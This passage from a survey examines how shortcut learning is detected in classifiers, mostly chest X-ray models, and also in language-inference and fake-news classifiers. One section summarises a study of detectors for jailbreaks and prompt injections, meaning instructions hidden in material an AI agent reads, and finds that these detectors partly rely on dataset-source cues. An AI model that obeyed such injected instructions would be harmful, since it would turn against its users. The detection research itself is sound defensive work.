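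Drains can also create an apparent difference between groups of patients. Earlier studies found that models detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other, and researchers looked for biological causes such as breast tissue. Olesen and colleagues noticed that in CheXpert, among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The AUC differed significantly between the sexes on an ordinary test set, but not after they equalised the prevalence of drains. Their models also gave higher scores to images with drains, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

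### MedCLIP and the choice of negatives

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much smaller gap. The researchers froze the image network of a model pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text, then trained 17 linear probes to detect collapsed lungs in NIH images. The probes are simple classifiers that read the network's internal activations at successive depths. The final probe had an AUC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

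This does not show that MedCLIP is free of the shortcut, because the study uses different negatives. Pedersen and colleagues compare drained positives with drained negatives and undrained positives with undrained negatives. The resulting AUCs are the within-group values A11 and A00, which cannot rule out a shortcut. Pairs that mix drained and undrained cases could reveal one, but they contribute only to the overall AUC.

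That figure is consistent with very different rankings. The study labels 1,692 of the 2,665 positives and 10,494 of the 22,931 negatives as having a drain. With those shares, the three published AUCs fit a probe that ranks 85% of the mixed pairs correctly, whichever case has the drain. They would equally fit a probe that ranks 95% correctly when the positive has the drain and 64% when the negative does.

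The other analyses give more cause for doubt. The final probe was poorly calibrated, so its probabilities did not match how often patients had the disease, and it was overconfident both with and without drains. Pedersen and colleagues also tracked the probes' confidence, defined as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, through the network. Confidence stayed low and stable up to the thirteenth block, then diverged between groups. It ended highest for positives, and higher for negatives with drains than for those without.

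They interpret the late split as a sign of a localised cue, because *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* found that planted squares affect late layers and planted noise affects early ones. This is fairly weak evidence, because a collapsed lung is also a localised feature, and distance from 0.5 does not show whether the probe was confidently right or confidently wrong.

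The drain labels are also a problem. Another network produced the drain labels for the negative images, and three of the five images that the researchers single out had a drain despite a "no drain" label. Of the other two, one was greyed out and one, from the Spanish collection PadChest, was an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. Five hand-picked images cannot give an error rate, but wrong drain labels mix the two groups and tend to shrink any gap between them.

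In PadChest, the AUC for collapsed lungs was higher overall (0.875) than on either make of scanner (0.801 and 0.852), as in the pooled pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues. Philips scanners took 78 of the 82 positives but only about half of the negatives, so ranking patients by scanner alone would give an AUC of 0.73. Only four positives came from the other make, however, so this is only weak evidence that the classifier used the scanner as a shortcut.

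### Other reasons for a gap between subgroups

A classifier can score badly on a subgroup without using a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 that caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, presumably because subtle fractures are hard to see.

Poor labels can have the same effect. A network that classified bone and joint X-rays as normal or abnormal had an AUC of 0.98 on images with metal hardware and 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the network was both trained and tested on poor labels.

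Groups may also differ in which diseases they have. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) samples the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group. This rules out a different mix of diseases as the explanation for a gap in scores, though severity within a finding can still differ between groups.

Someone has to name the subgroup before any of these comparisons can be made. Clustering can suggest candidates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the images of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. The same method found nothing useful in the bone X-rays.

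Olesen and colleagues used a more elaborate version and found a cue they had not been looking for. The model seemed to treat heart monitor wires as a sign of atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung loses its air. They inspected samples from the clusters on which the model did best and worst. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the sample from the worst cluster and 10% of the sample from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, wires appeared in 50% of the sample from the worst cluster and 99% of the sample from the best.

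Both approaches may miss some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records do not describe subtle differences in how a machine acquires an image. Clustering on a network's internal features may also miss these differences, since training tends to make networks discard that kind of variation.

### Matching the negatives to the positives

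A stronger design keeps the same positives in every test set and chooses negatives that resemble them. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. Every test set contained the same 207 X-rays with a fracture. The matched sets paired each of these with the most similar X-ray without a fracture, and each successive set used more variables to judge similarity.

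| Negatives in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All available | 0.78 |
| Chosen at random, one per fracture | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched also on scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

Results on the random set show that shrinking the test set does not in itself lower the classifier's score. On the fully matched set, the classifier did no better than guessing (the 95% interval for its AUC runs from 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem. A model that used the hospital variables but not the X-ray had an AUC of 0.89, well above the image classifier's 0.78.

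The fractures, the hospital and the method of deriving labels all stayed the same, so fracture severity and label quality cannot explain this drop. The negatives, however, may have become harder to tell apart from fractures. An old patient who has just fallen may have worn or previously injured hips that look more like a fracture than a young patient's do. This might explain part of the fall to 0.67, but it is a less convincing explanation for the further fall to 0.52, which came after matching on variables such as the scanner.

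The result is weaker evidence about neural networks in general. Badgeley and colleagues reduced each X-ray to ten numbers before classifying it, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them, so the classifier had plenty of information about scanners but perhaps little about bones. The training set also had only 572 fractures.

They repeated the test on the hip-fracture model that did worse on subtle fractures, and its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched negatives. That model used a closer view of the hip joint at a higher resolution and had about twice as many training images, with a much higher share of fractures. The researchers had fewer variables to match on, so the test could have missed a shortcut. Even so, the model is a useful counterexample because it had a clear gap between subgroups but showed no sign of relying on the variables that the researchers could balance.

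### Testing at another hospital

External testing, which means testing on data from a source not used in training, is much more common than matching. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested each network on held-out images from its training sources and on images from elsewhere.

| Training source | AUC, same source | AUC, other training hospital | AUC, Indiana |
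|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant: those between NIH and Mount Sinai in each direction, and the drop from 0.931 to 0.815. The last is the largest and the easiest to misread, because the network trained on both hospitals ranked Indiana's patients at least as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital. Its score fell because telling the two hospitals apart had raised its score on the pooled test set but could not do so on Indiana's.

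The hospitals also differed in their patients and labeling rules. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai used a looser labeling rule than the others, counting pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility.

To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues retrained the network on mixtures of NIH and Mount Sinai patients, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When they set the rate at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out images and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, because they changed only the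 link between hospital and disease.

Early models for detecting COVID-19 could exploit an even stronger link. Their developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and all other X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's account of the research, calls this worst-case confounding.

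In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset by combining 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites with the NIH's 112,120 X-rays. Their networks did very well on held-out images from this dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain. If performance is measured as AUC above the chance level of 0.5, such a loss would reduce an AUC of 0.99 to about 0.75. They had expected the Spanish dataset to be safer because all its images came from one region, but networks trained on it also did badly on the first dataset.

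They then checked two other explanations for the gap. Published images may show unusually clear disease, so they relabelled the Spanish images to count only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, as it did with simpler models, so an overly flexible network is an unlikely cause.

Even the external score may have been too high, because some of it could come from shortcuts that the two datasets share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that differences in how patients were positioned carried over from one to the other.

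Later work suggests that the problem varies with how the data are assembled. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether image sharpness or contrast alone could separate COVID-19 cases from the rest. Either cue could do so in COVIDx, an early open collection put together by computer scientists, but neither could in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test covered only those two cues.

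A drop on an external test set is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a drop on a matched one, because a new hospital changes the patients, scanners, disease severity and labelling rules at once. Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second, mostly later set of patients from the same institution. The absence of a drop is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use shortcuts, since cues such as drains predict the label at many hospitals.

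With a matched set, researchers choose what to change and can hold the positives constant, but they can balance only recorded variables. An external set may remove a cue that nobody has thought of, so it remains the better check on whether a model will work elsewhere.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

Researchers with many datasets can run an external test for each. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) does this for classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models. These include jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails. The paper uses a collection of 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones and six contain both, so a classifier can get many prompts right just by recognising which dataset they come from.

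The classifiers were linear models that took a language model's internal activations as input. In ordinary cross-validation, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained a classifier on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, repeated this for each dataset, and then pooled the predictions.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
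|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop also appears on datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, so recognising all-malicious or all-benign sources doesn't fully explain it. With Llama, the average gap on five of these mixed datasets was 12.5 points. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, but this does not show that the malicious-prompt classifier used that information.

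Differences in case mix are a serious alternative explanation for a low score on a held-out dataset. Leaving a dataset out of training may remove the only examples of some type of attack, so the classifier is tested on a new type of attack as well as a new source. Results on a single dataset can also vary widely between classifiers. The classifier based on Llama detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at AI agents, while the one based on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

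The pooling may also exaggerate the drop. A pooled AUC ranks scores from 17 separately trained classifiers against each other, and Fomin reports that the best threshold varied widely between them. Scores on different scales can lower the pooled AUC even if each classifier separates its own prompts well.

Fomin also measured how far each feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each will have a recognisable meaning. If w is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i, its retention is:

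retention = the smallest value of w(−i) / w over all datasets i

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0 means that its weight depended on one dataset, and a negative value means that the feature switched to counting towards the other class. One feature was much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, yet kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. Comparing how often it fired in each class would have made it look like a sign of an attack.

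With a retention cutoff of 0.5, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama count as shortcuts, and 44% on Gemma. On Llama, the share rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Low retention doesn't always indicate a shortcut. A feature that responds to a real type of attack will lose its weight if the omitted dataset held nearly all the examples of that attack, and a linear classifier can shift weight between two features that carry similar information.

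Removing the 14 features that fell below the cutoff on Llama lowered the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

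## Masking or editing the input to see whether the score survives

Researchers can test for shortcuts on the same patients by altering the inputs, whereas a new test set usually changes the patients along with the cue. In a masking test, they remove the part of the input that the task needs, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray, and check whether the AUC stays above 0.5. If it does, something in the rest of the image predicts the label. In an editing test, they change only a suspected cue and check whether the prediction changes. This gives more direct evidence that the classifier relies on the cue, but researchers need to have a specific cue in mind. A masking test only requires someone to mark the region of interest.

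### Chest X-rays without lungs

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran masking tests on 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, using lung outlines drawn by a segmentation network. They prepared five versions of the images and tested detection of five conditions: collapsed lung, pneumonia, atelectasis, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) and fluid around the lungs (effusion).

| Version | What the image still shows |
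|---|---|
| Full | Everything |
| No lungs | Everything outside the outline of the lungs |
| No lungs, box | Everything outside a rectangle drawn around the lungs |
| Only lungs | The area inside the outline |
| Only lungs, box | The area inside the rectangle, including the heart |

They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network pretrained on everyday photographs, five times on each version, using a different split of the data each time. They then tested every model on all five versions.

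Models trained and tested on images with the lungs hidden still did well. Even when the rectangle hid a large part of the picture, the lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. For effusion, the models scored between 0.85 and 0.93 when tested on the same version of the images they were trained on.

A network might reach such scores by using traits such as the patient's age, since old people get more pneumonia. As a baseline, Sourget and colleagues fitted a simple model to the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUC ranged from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart, and the image models scored higher on every condition. However, the baseline leaves out the make of scanner. In the PadChest images that Pedersen and colleagues used, the make of scanner alone predicted collapsed lungs about as well.

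A network trained only on X-rays without lungs has to use whatever is left, so its score shows that the data contain a usable cue, but not that an ordinary network would use that cue when the lungs are visible. The models trained on full images provide better evidence on that point. For all five conditions, they scored higher on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. On the lung-only images, their scores were close to chance or below it for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia.

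Sourget and colleagues also enlarged the masks step by step. For most conditions, the full-image models' score fell most sharply once the mask covered most of the picture. For pneumonia, the score stayed above chance until the picture was completely black.

A radiology resident with five years' experience read 75 test images to check whether the masked ones still held signs that a doctor would recognise. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when a mask follows the outline of the lungs. The low count supports the suspicion of a shortcut, but the resident also found the full images difficult, partly because nothing indicated the direction of the beam. A network may also pick up real signs of disease that people overlook.

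Sourget and colleagues cite two earlier tests of this kind. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues classified skin lesions after removing the lesion from the picture. In 2021, Hemelings and colleagues still got good results on glaucoma after removing the optic disc, the part of the eye that doctors examine for the disease. Both teams trained and tested on the same kind of masked image, and neither checked whether clinicians could read the images. Hemelings and colleagues present the surviving score as a discovery about the disease in their title, *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*. A masking test cannot distinguish such a discovery from a shortcut without further evidence about what remains in the image.

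### What a mask leaves behind

A mask that follows the lungs leaves a black shape whose outline may carry information about the disease. For example, fluid can hide the bottom of a lung, and the segmentation network then draws the lung shorter. Sourget and colleagues used rectangles to remove this information, but a rectangle still shows the height and width of the lungs, and parts of the effusion or the heart may lie outside it. Some of the score that remains after masking may therefore come from real signs of disease.

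Masked images also differ from anything in the training data of a model trained on full images, so a low score may be due to the unfamiliar large black areas. The models' internal features give some support to this objection. Sourget and colleagues measured how similar these features were for full and masked versions of an image, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The average was 0.90 for images without lungs and 0.76 for images with only lungs. Keeping only the lungs therefore changed the features more, which could partly explain the poor score on those images. Training a separate model for each version avoids this problem, but again leaves open whether an ordinary model would use the same cues.

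The researchers expected models trained on X-rays with the lungs masked out to fail on another hospital's images, because many shortcuts are specific to one dataset. On 22,004 X-rays from the NIH collection, these models scored only 0.51 to 0.63. But models trained on only the area inside the lung outline did no better, at 0.53 to 0.60, and models trained on full images scored only 0.56 to 0.72. The NIH images were all unmasked, so the lung-only models were tested on images that were both from a new hospital and of a new kind. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the lungs contain information that carries over between hospitals.

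### A clean masking result that was misleading

Sourget and colleagues also tested glaucoma detection on Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. To diagnose glaucoma, doctors look partly at how much of the optic disc is filled by the cup, a hollow in its middle. When the researchers trained and tested on the same version of the images, the scores looked like those of a sound model.

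| Version of the eye photographs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.68 |
| No disc | 0.58 |
| No disc, box | 0.44 |
| Only disc | 0.78 |
| Only disc, box | 0.64 |

They then enlarged the masks in only one class of test images. Disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, so this should have had little effect on a model that relied on the cup. But the AUC of the disc-only model rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there. The model was using the right region but relying, at least in part, on the wrong property of it. The researchers also used SHAP, but its attribution maps highlighted the disc without showing which feature of it mattered.

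The AUC of 1.0 shows that size can drive the output, but it doesn't show how much of the original 0.78 came from size. Enlarging every mask in one class makes size a perfect cue, far stronger than any natural difference between patients' discs. Still, disc size varies between populations, so a model this sensitive to it could perform worse for some of them.

### Changing only the cue

Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray is harder than pasting a coloured patch beside a mole, because the edit has to fill in the anatomy behind the pacemaker. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) presents FastDiME, a method that does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The edited image is a counterfactual, which shows how the same X-ray might have looked without the pacemaker.

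1. Train a diffusion model on the image collection, and a separate classifier to recognise the cue. For medical images, Weng and colleagues trained this cue classifier on diseased patients only, so that it would be less likely to mistake signs of the disease for signs of the cue.
2. Add a moderate amount of noise to the original image.
3. Estimate what the noisy image would look like without the noise.
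4. Run the cue classifier on this estimate and work out which changes to the pixels would make the cue disappear (or appear) while keeping the picture close to the original. Remove a little noise, nudging the image in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no noise remains. From halfway through, mark the pixels where the estimate clearly differs from the original and reset all the others.
6. Give the original and the edited image to the model under test and compare its predictions.

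The estimate in step 3 is:

clean estimate = (noisy image − √(1 − a) · estimated noise) / √a

Here a falls from near 1, when there is almost no noise, towards 0, when there is almost only noise. The older method, DiME, ran a whole second diffusion process at every step to get a clean image. DiME took about 12 hours to edit 1,000 photographs of faces, and FastDiME took 46 minutes.

To check the test, Weng and colleagues built training sets in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive images showed the cue. A classifier trained on a more biased set should react more strongly when the cue changes. They measured this reaction as the average absolute change in predicted probability on a balanced test set.

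| Cue and task | Positives with the cue in training | AUC, biased as in training | AUC, balanced | Average change after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
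| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The reaction grew with the bias in both cases, as it did for rulers beside skin lesions and smiles in photographs of faces. Weng and colleagues argue that the edits provide information that the AUCs don't. If pacemakers usually appear with text markers on the X-ray, a drop in AUC doesn't show which of the two the model uses, but removing only the pacemaker shows whether the model uses it. The test images also don't need diagnoses, because the method compares the model's predictions before and after the edit.

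The size of the change is hard to interpret without its direction. The balanced pacemaker model's score changed by 0.12, almost as much as the fully biased drain model's, even though learning the shortcut would not have helped it in training. Removing pacemakers lowered the fully biased model's probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, but left the balanced model's average almost unchanged. Most of the balanced model's 0.12 therefore came from increases and decreases that cancelled out, perhaps because of small disturbances from the editing.

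A small change can also mean that the edit failed to remove the cue. Removing drains lowered the fully biased model's probability of a collapsed lung by only 0.04, although its AUC of 0.65 on the balanced set suggests heavy reliance on them. When Weng and colleagues checked their edits with the cue classifier, its confidence changed by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. The edits had probably left many drains partly visible.

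### Removing the disease and keeping the cue

An editor can also change too much. Diffusion models learn from the same biased collections as classifiers, so an editor may have learned that drains and collapsed lungs go together and remove both when asked to remove one. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used LANCE, an earlier editing method that takes only a text instruction, to remove a collapsed lung, and the drain disappeared too.

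RadEdit prevents this with two masks, an edit mask for what must change and a keep mask for what must stay. The method first works out a sequence of noise from which the diffusion model can rebuild the original X-ray. It then rebuilds the image, applying a text instruction such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process" only inside the edit mask. After each step, it restores everything inside the keep mask. Areas covered by neither mask can adjust slightly, which avoids visible seams. A separate model compares the change in the image with the change in its description, and the researchers discard edits where the two match poorly.

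In this approach, researchers edit images to remove the disease but keep the suspected cue, because images with the cue but not the disease are rare in real collections. The CANDID-PTX collection had only 16 real test images that showed a drain without a collapsed lung, and editing produced 628 more.

Pérez-García and colleagues used the method on two familiar shortcuts. They trained one classifier to detect COVID-19 using positive images from Spain and negative images from an American collection, following the set-up of DeGrave and colleagues. They trained the other to detect collapsed lungs using CANDID-PTX. For each task, they also trained a comparison model that had less opportunity or incentive to use the shortcut.

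| Model | Accuracy, real test images | Accuracy, disease edited out |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, classes from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, both classes from Spain | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, comparison model | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The first model still labelled almost 95% of the edited images as COVID-19. Clumsy editing probably doesn't explain this, because the comparison model did as well on the edited images as on the real ones. For collapsed lungs, the comparison model had also learned to outline the collapse and the drain. It lost only 12 points, while the ordinary model lost 75.

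The control doesn't rule out that the comparison models are less sensitive to traces of editing. Also, every edited image is negative, so a model that labeled every X-ray healthy would score 100%. Accuracy on these images measures only false positives at one threshold, and the fall from 99.1% to 5.5% compares a test set containing both classes with one containing only negatives. Ranking the edited images against their originals would give an AUC and avoid this problem.

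Pérez-García and colleagues also measured how much their edits disturbed the rest of the picture. They added fluid to images of healthy lungs and checked whether a segmentation model's outline still matched the original one. The overlap score was 95.5 before editing, 93.9 after RadEdit, and 80.1 after LANCE using the same method to recover the noise. RadEdit is more precise, but someone has to draw the masks, and it cannot separate a cue from a disease that overlaps it. The researchers say they cannot completely rule out unwanted changes, and that the model they use to filter poor edits may be biased.

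### Hiding half of a text

Language researchers use a masking test called the partial-input baseline. It is best known from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The task makes no sense without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It still got 67% right on SNLI, a widely used dataset, where always choosing the most common answer gets 34%. On the more varied MultiNLI, it got about 53%.

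The people who wrote the hypotheses introduced the cues. One worker, asked to contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, wrote that she was "not taking money for any of her sticks". Negation came to signal contradiction, and added reasons or purposes the open category. Sentence length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses whose words and punctuation marks totaled at least 12 belonged to the open category.

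*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that examples written by language models also contain cues that let hypothesis-only classifiers succeed, and that classifiers trained on one model's examples work better on other models' examples than on SNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test data into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models given both premise and hypothesis scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap is consistent with that, but examples without an obvious cue may also be harder in other ways.

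Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the premise by editing it. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-based model had answered correctly, then rewrote only the premise so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old answer. They wrote 300 such examples for SNLI and 300 for a related task. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained on the full examples, got about 73% of the SNLI edits right, against 91% on the ordinary test set, while the word-based model got 16% of the edits right.

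So the full model did use the premise, although it could have done fairly well on the data without doing so. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning sign but not proof. Their results are less uniform than their title suggests, since accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned an open example into an implied one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and datasets and found that full-input models may still rely on partial cues, depending on the task and the data.

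Even if a partial-input baseline fails, the dataset may still contain a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that only the combination reveals the label. A classifier given one sentence learns nothing about the label from its code word, but a classifier given both can score 100% without understanding either sentence. The same could happen with images if a cue lay partly inside the mask and partly outside it.

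### A fake-news collection with many cues

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, shows why a score that survives the removal of known cues may not be reassuring. The study examines a popular collection of 21,417 real news articles, all from one news agency, and 23,481 fake ones from other publishers. Classifiers routinely score above 98% on it.

Verma first tested a classifier that used only each article's subject label, not its text. It made no mistakes, because real and fake articles never share a subject label. The texts also had obvious cues. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set.

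A simple word-based classifier using only titles and texts had an F1 score of 0.994 (F1 combines the share of fake articles caught with the share of flagged articles that are fake, and 1 is perfect). Removing the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the score to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the greatest weight in the classifier and retrained it, and the score was still 0.926.

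The remaining cues were mostly house style. Weekdays and phrases for quoting sources predicted real news, and words such as "video" and "featured image" predicted fake news. A shortcut spread across thousands of words is very hard to remove by deleting words, so a score that survives deletion is weak evidence that the classifier has learned the task. It would be better evidence if the remaining text could plausibly show whether a story is true, but these classifiers used no facts beyond the article.

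Tests on other data gave clearer results. Three models trained on the news articles had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.57 on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements. The statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so the change of format may explain part of the drop. A test on articles from the original collection, but on subjects absent from training, changed the format much less. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell from 0.9995 on the ordinary test set to 0.948 on the new subjects for the best word-based model. For DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model, it fell from 1.000 to an average of 0.861 over five training runs. DistilBERT depended more on cues tied to the subject or publisher, even though it scored slightly higher on the ordinary test set.

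### Finding and editing cues automatically

Most editing tests require someone to suspect a cue first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step for text. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false, such as one that checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation. Statistical tests then keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Ten patterns passed these tests on MultiNLI.

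A screening test then checks whether the classifier relies on a pattern when it conflicts with the correct label. For example, if negation is associated with contradiction, the test measures how often the classifier still answers "contradiction" on examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. A pattern passes if this rate is higher than the rate for examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before 2020 whose shortcuts are well known. This suggests that the models rely on these patterns, but sentences with negations may differ in other ways that confuse a classifier.

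In the counterfactual check, GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern. The program then checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct answer is unchanged. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

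By this standard, BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Removing words shared by the premise and hypothesis had the largest effect on BERT, lowering the probability of "implied" by about 15 points. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, did not meet the standard for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not mean that a model relies on it. That is true, but this case is a poor example. BERT's average fall was 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns it was judged to exploit, and the test had only 27 pairs of texts, probably too few to detect a real effect of that size.

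The check found no exploited patterns in two collections of film reviews, where the candidates were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". The edited reviews still expressed their opinion through other words, and BERT's predictions hardly changed. BERT evidently did not depend on those particular words, although using them is part of judging a review's opinion.

The quality of the edits matters here as much as it does for X-rays. A human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 kept the correct answer. On a strict reading, five of the 50 inference examples did not, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edits change the correct answer, even a model that classifies them correctly will assign a lower average probability to the original answer, by as much as 10 points in the worst case. Some of the smaller effects could therefore come from faulty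 edits. However, RoBERTa was tested on the same edits and showed no significant effect for three patterns that significantly affected BERT. As the stronger model, it should have responded to changed meanings at least as often.

Edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured fall in score is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. In a collection of online comments, all ten patterns passed when GPT-4o could remove them together, but when GPT-4o had to remove only the use of interjections, that pattern failed on BERT.

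*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) edits more narrowly. It studies models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, and moves one cue within the record of a run while leaving the error in place. It also measures accuracy after the move, because a judge that depends on the cue may then give a wrong answer other than the one the cue now points to. A test that only counts how often predictions follow the cue would miss this reliance.

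## Training models with more or less of the shortcut

An editing test shows how one trained model reacts to a cue. Researchers can also retrain the model after making the cue more useful, less useful or harder to learn. Weng and colleagues did this with graded training sets to check their edits. If a cue causes a model's errors, the errors should increase when the cue is made more useful and decrease when it is made less useful or harder to learn.

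### Encoding a cue and using it

For each image, a network computes an embedding, a list of numbers from which its last layer computes the diagnosis. The network encodes a cue if a second program can detect the cue from the embedding. It uses the cue if changing the cue changes the diagnosis. A network can encode a cue without using it, but it can't use a cue it doesn't encode.

Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks on NIH X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs (effusion), atelectasis or any abnormality. They then froze them and trained a linear model to predict the patient's age from the networks' embeddings. Its average error was 11.3 to 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained on age from the start. The disease models had therefore picked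 up some information about age. Their error rates also varied with age, but the two facts could be unrelated.

### Shortcut testing

To test whether the two are related, Brown and colleagues retrain the network many times, varying the amount of age information in the embedding.

1. Give the network two outputs, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. One head predicts the disease and the other predicts age.
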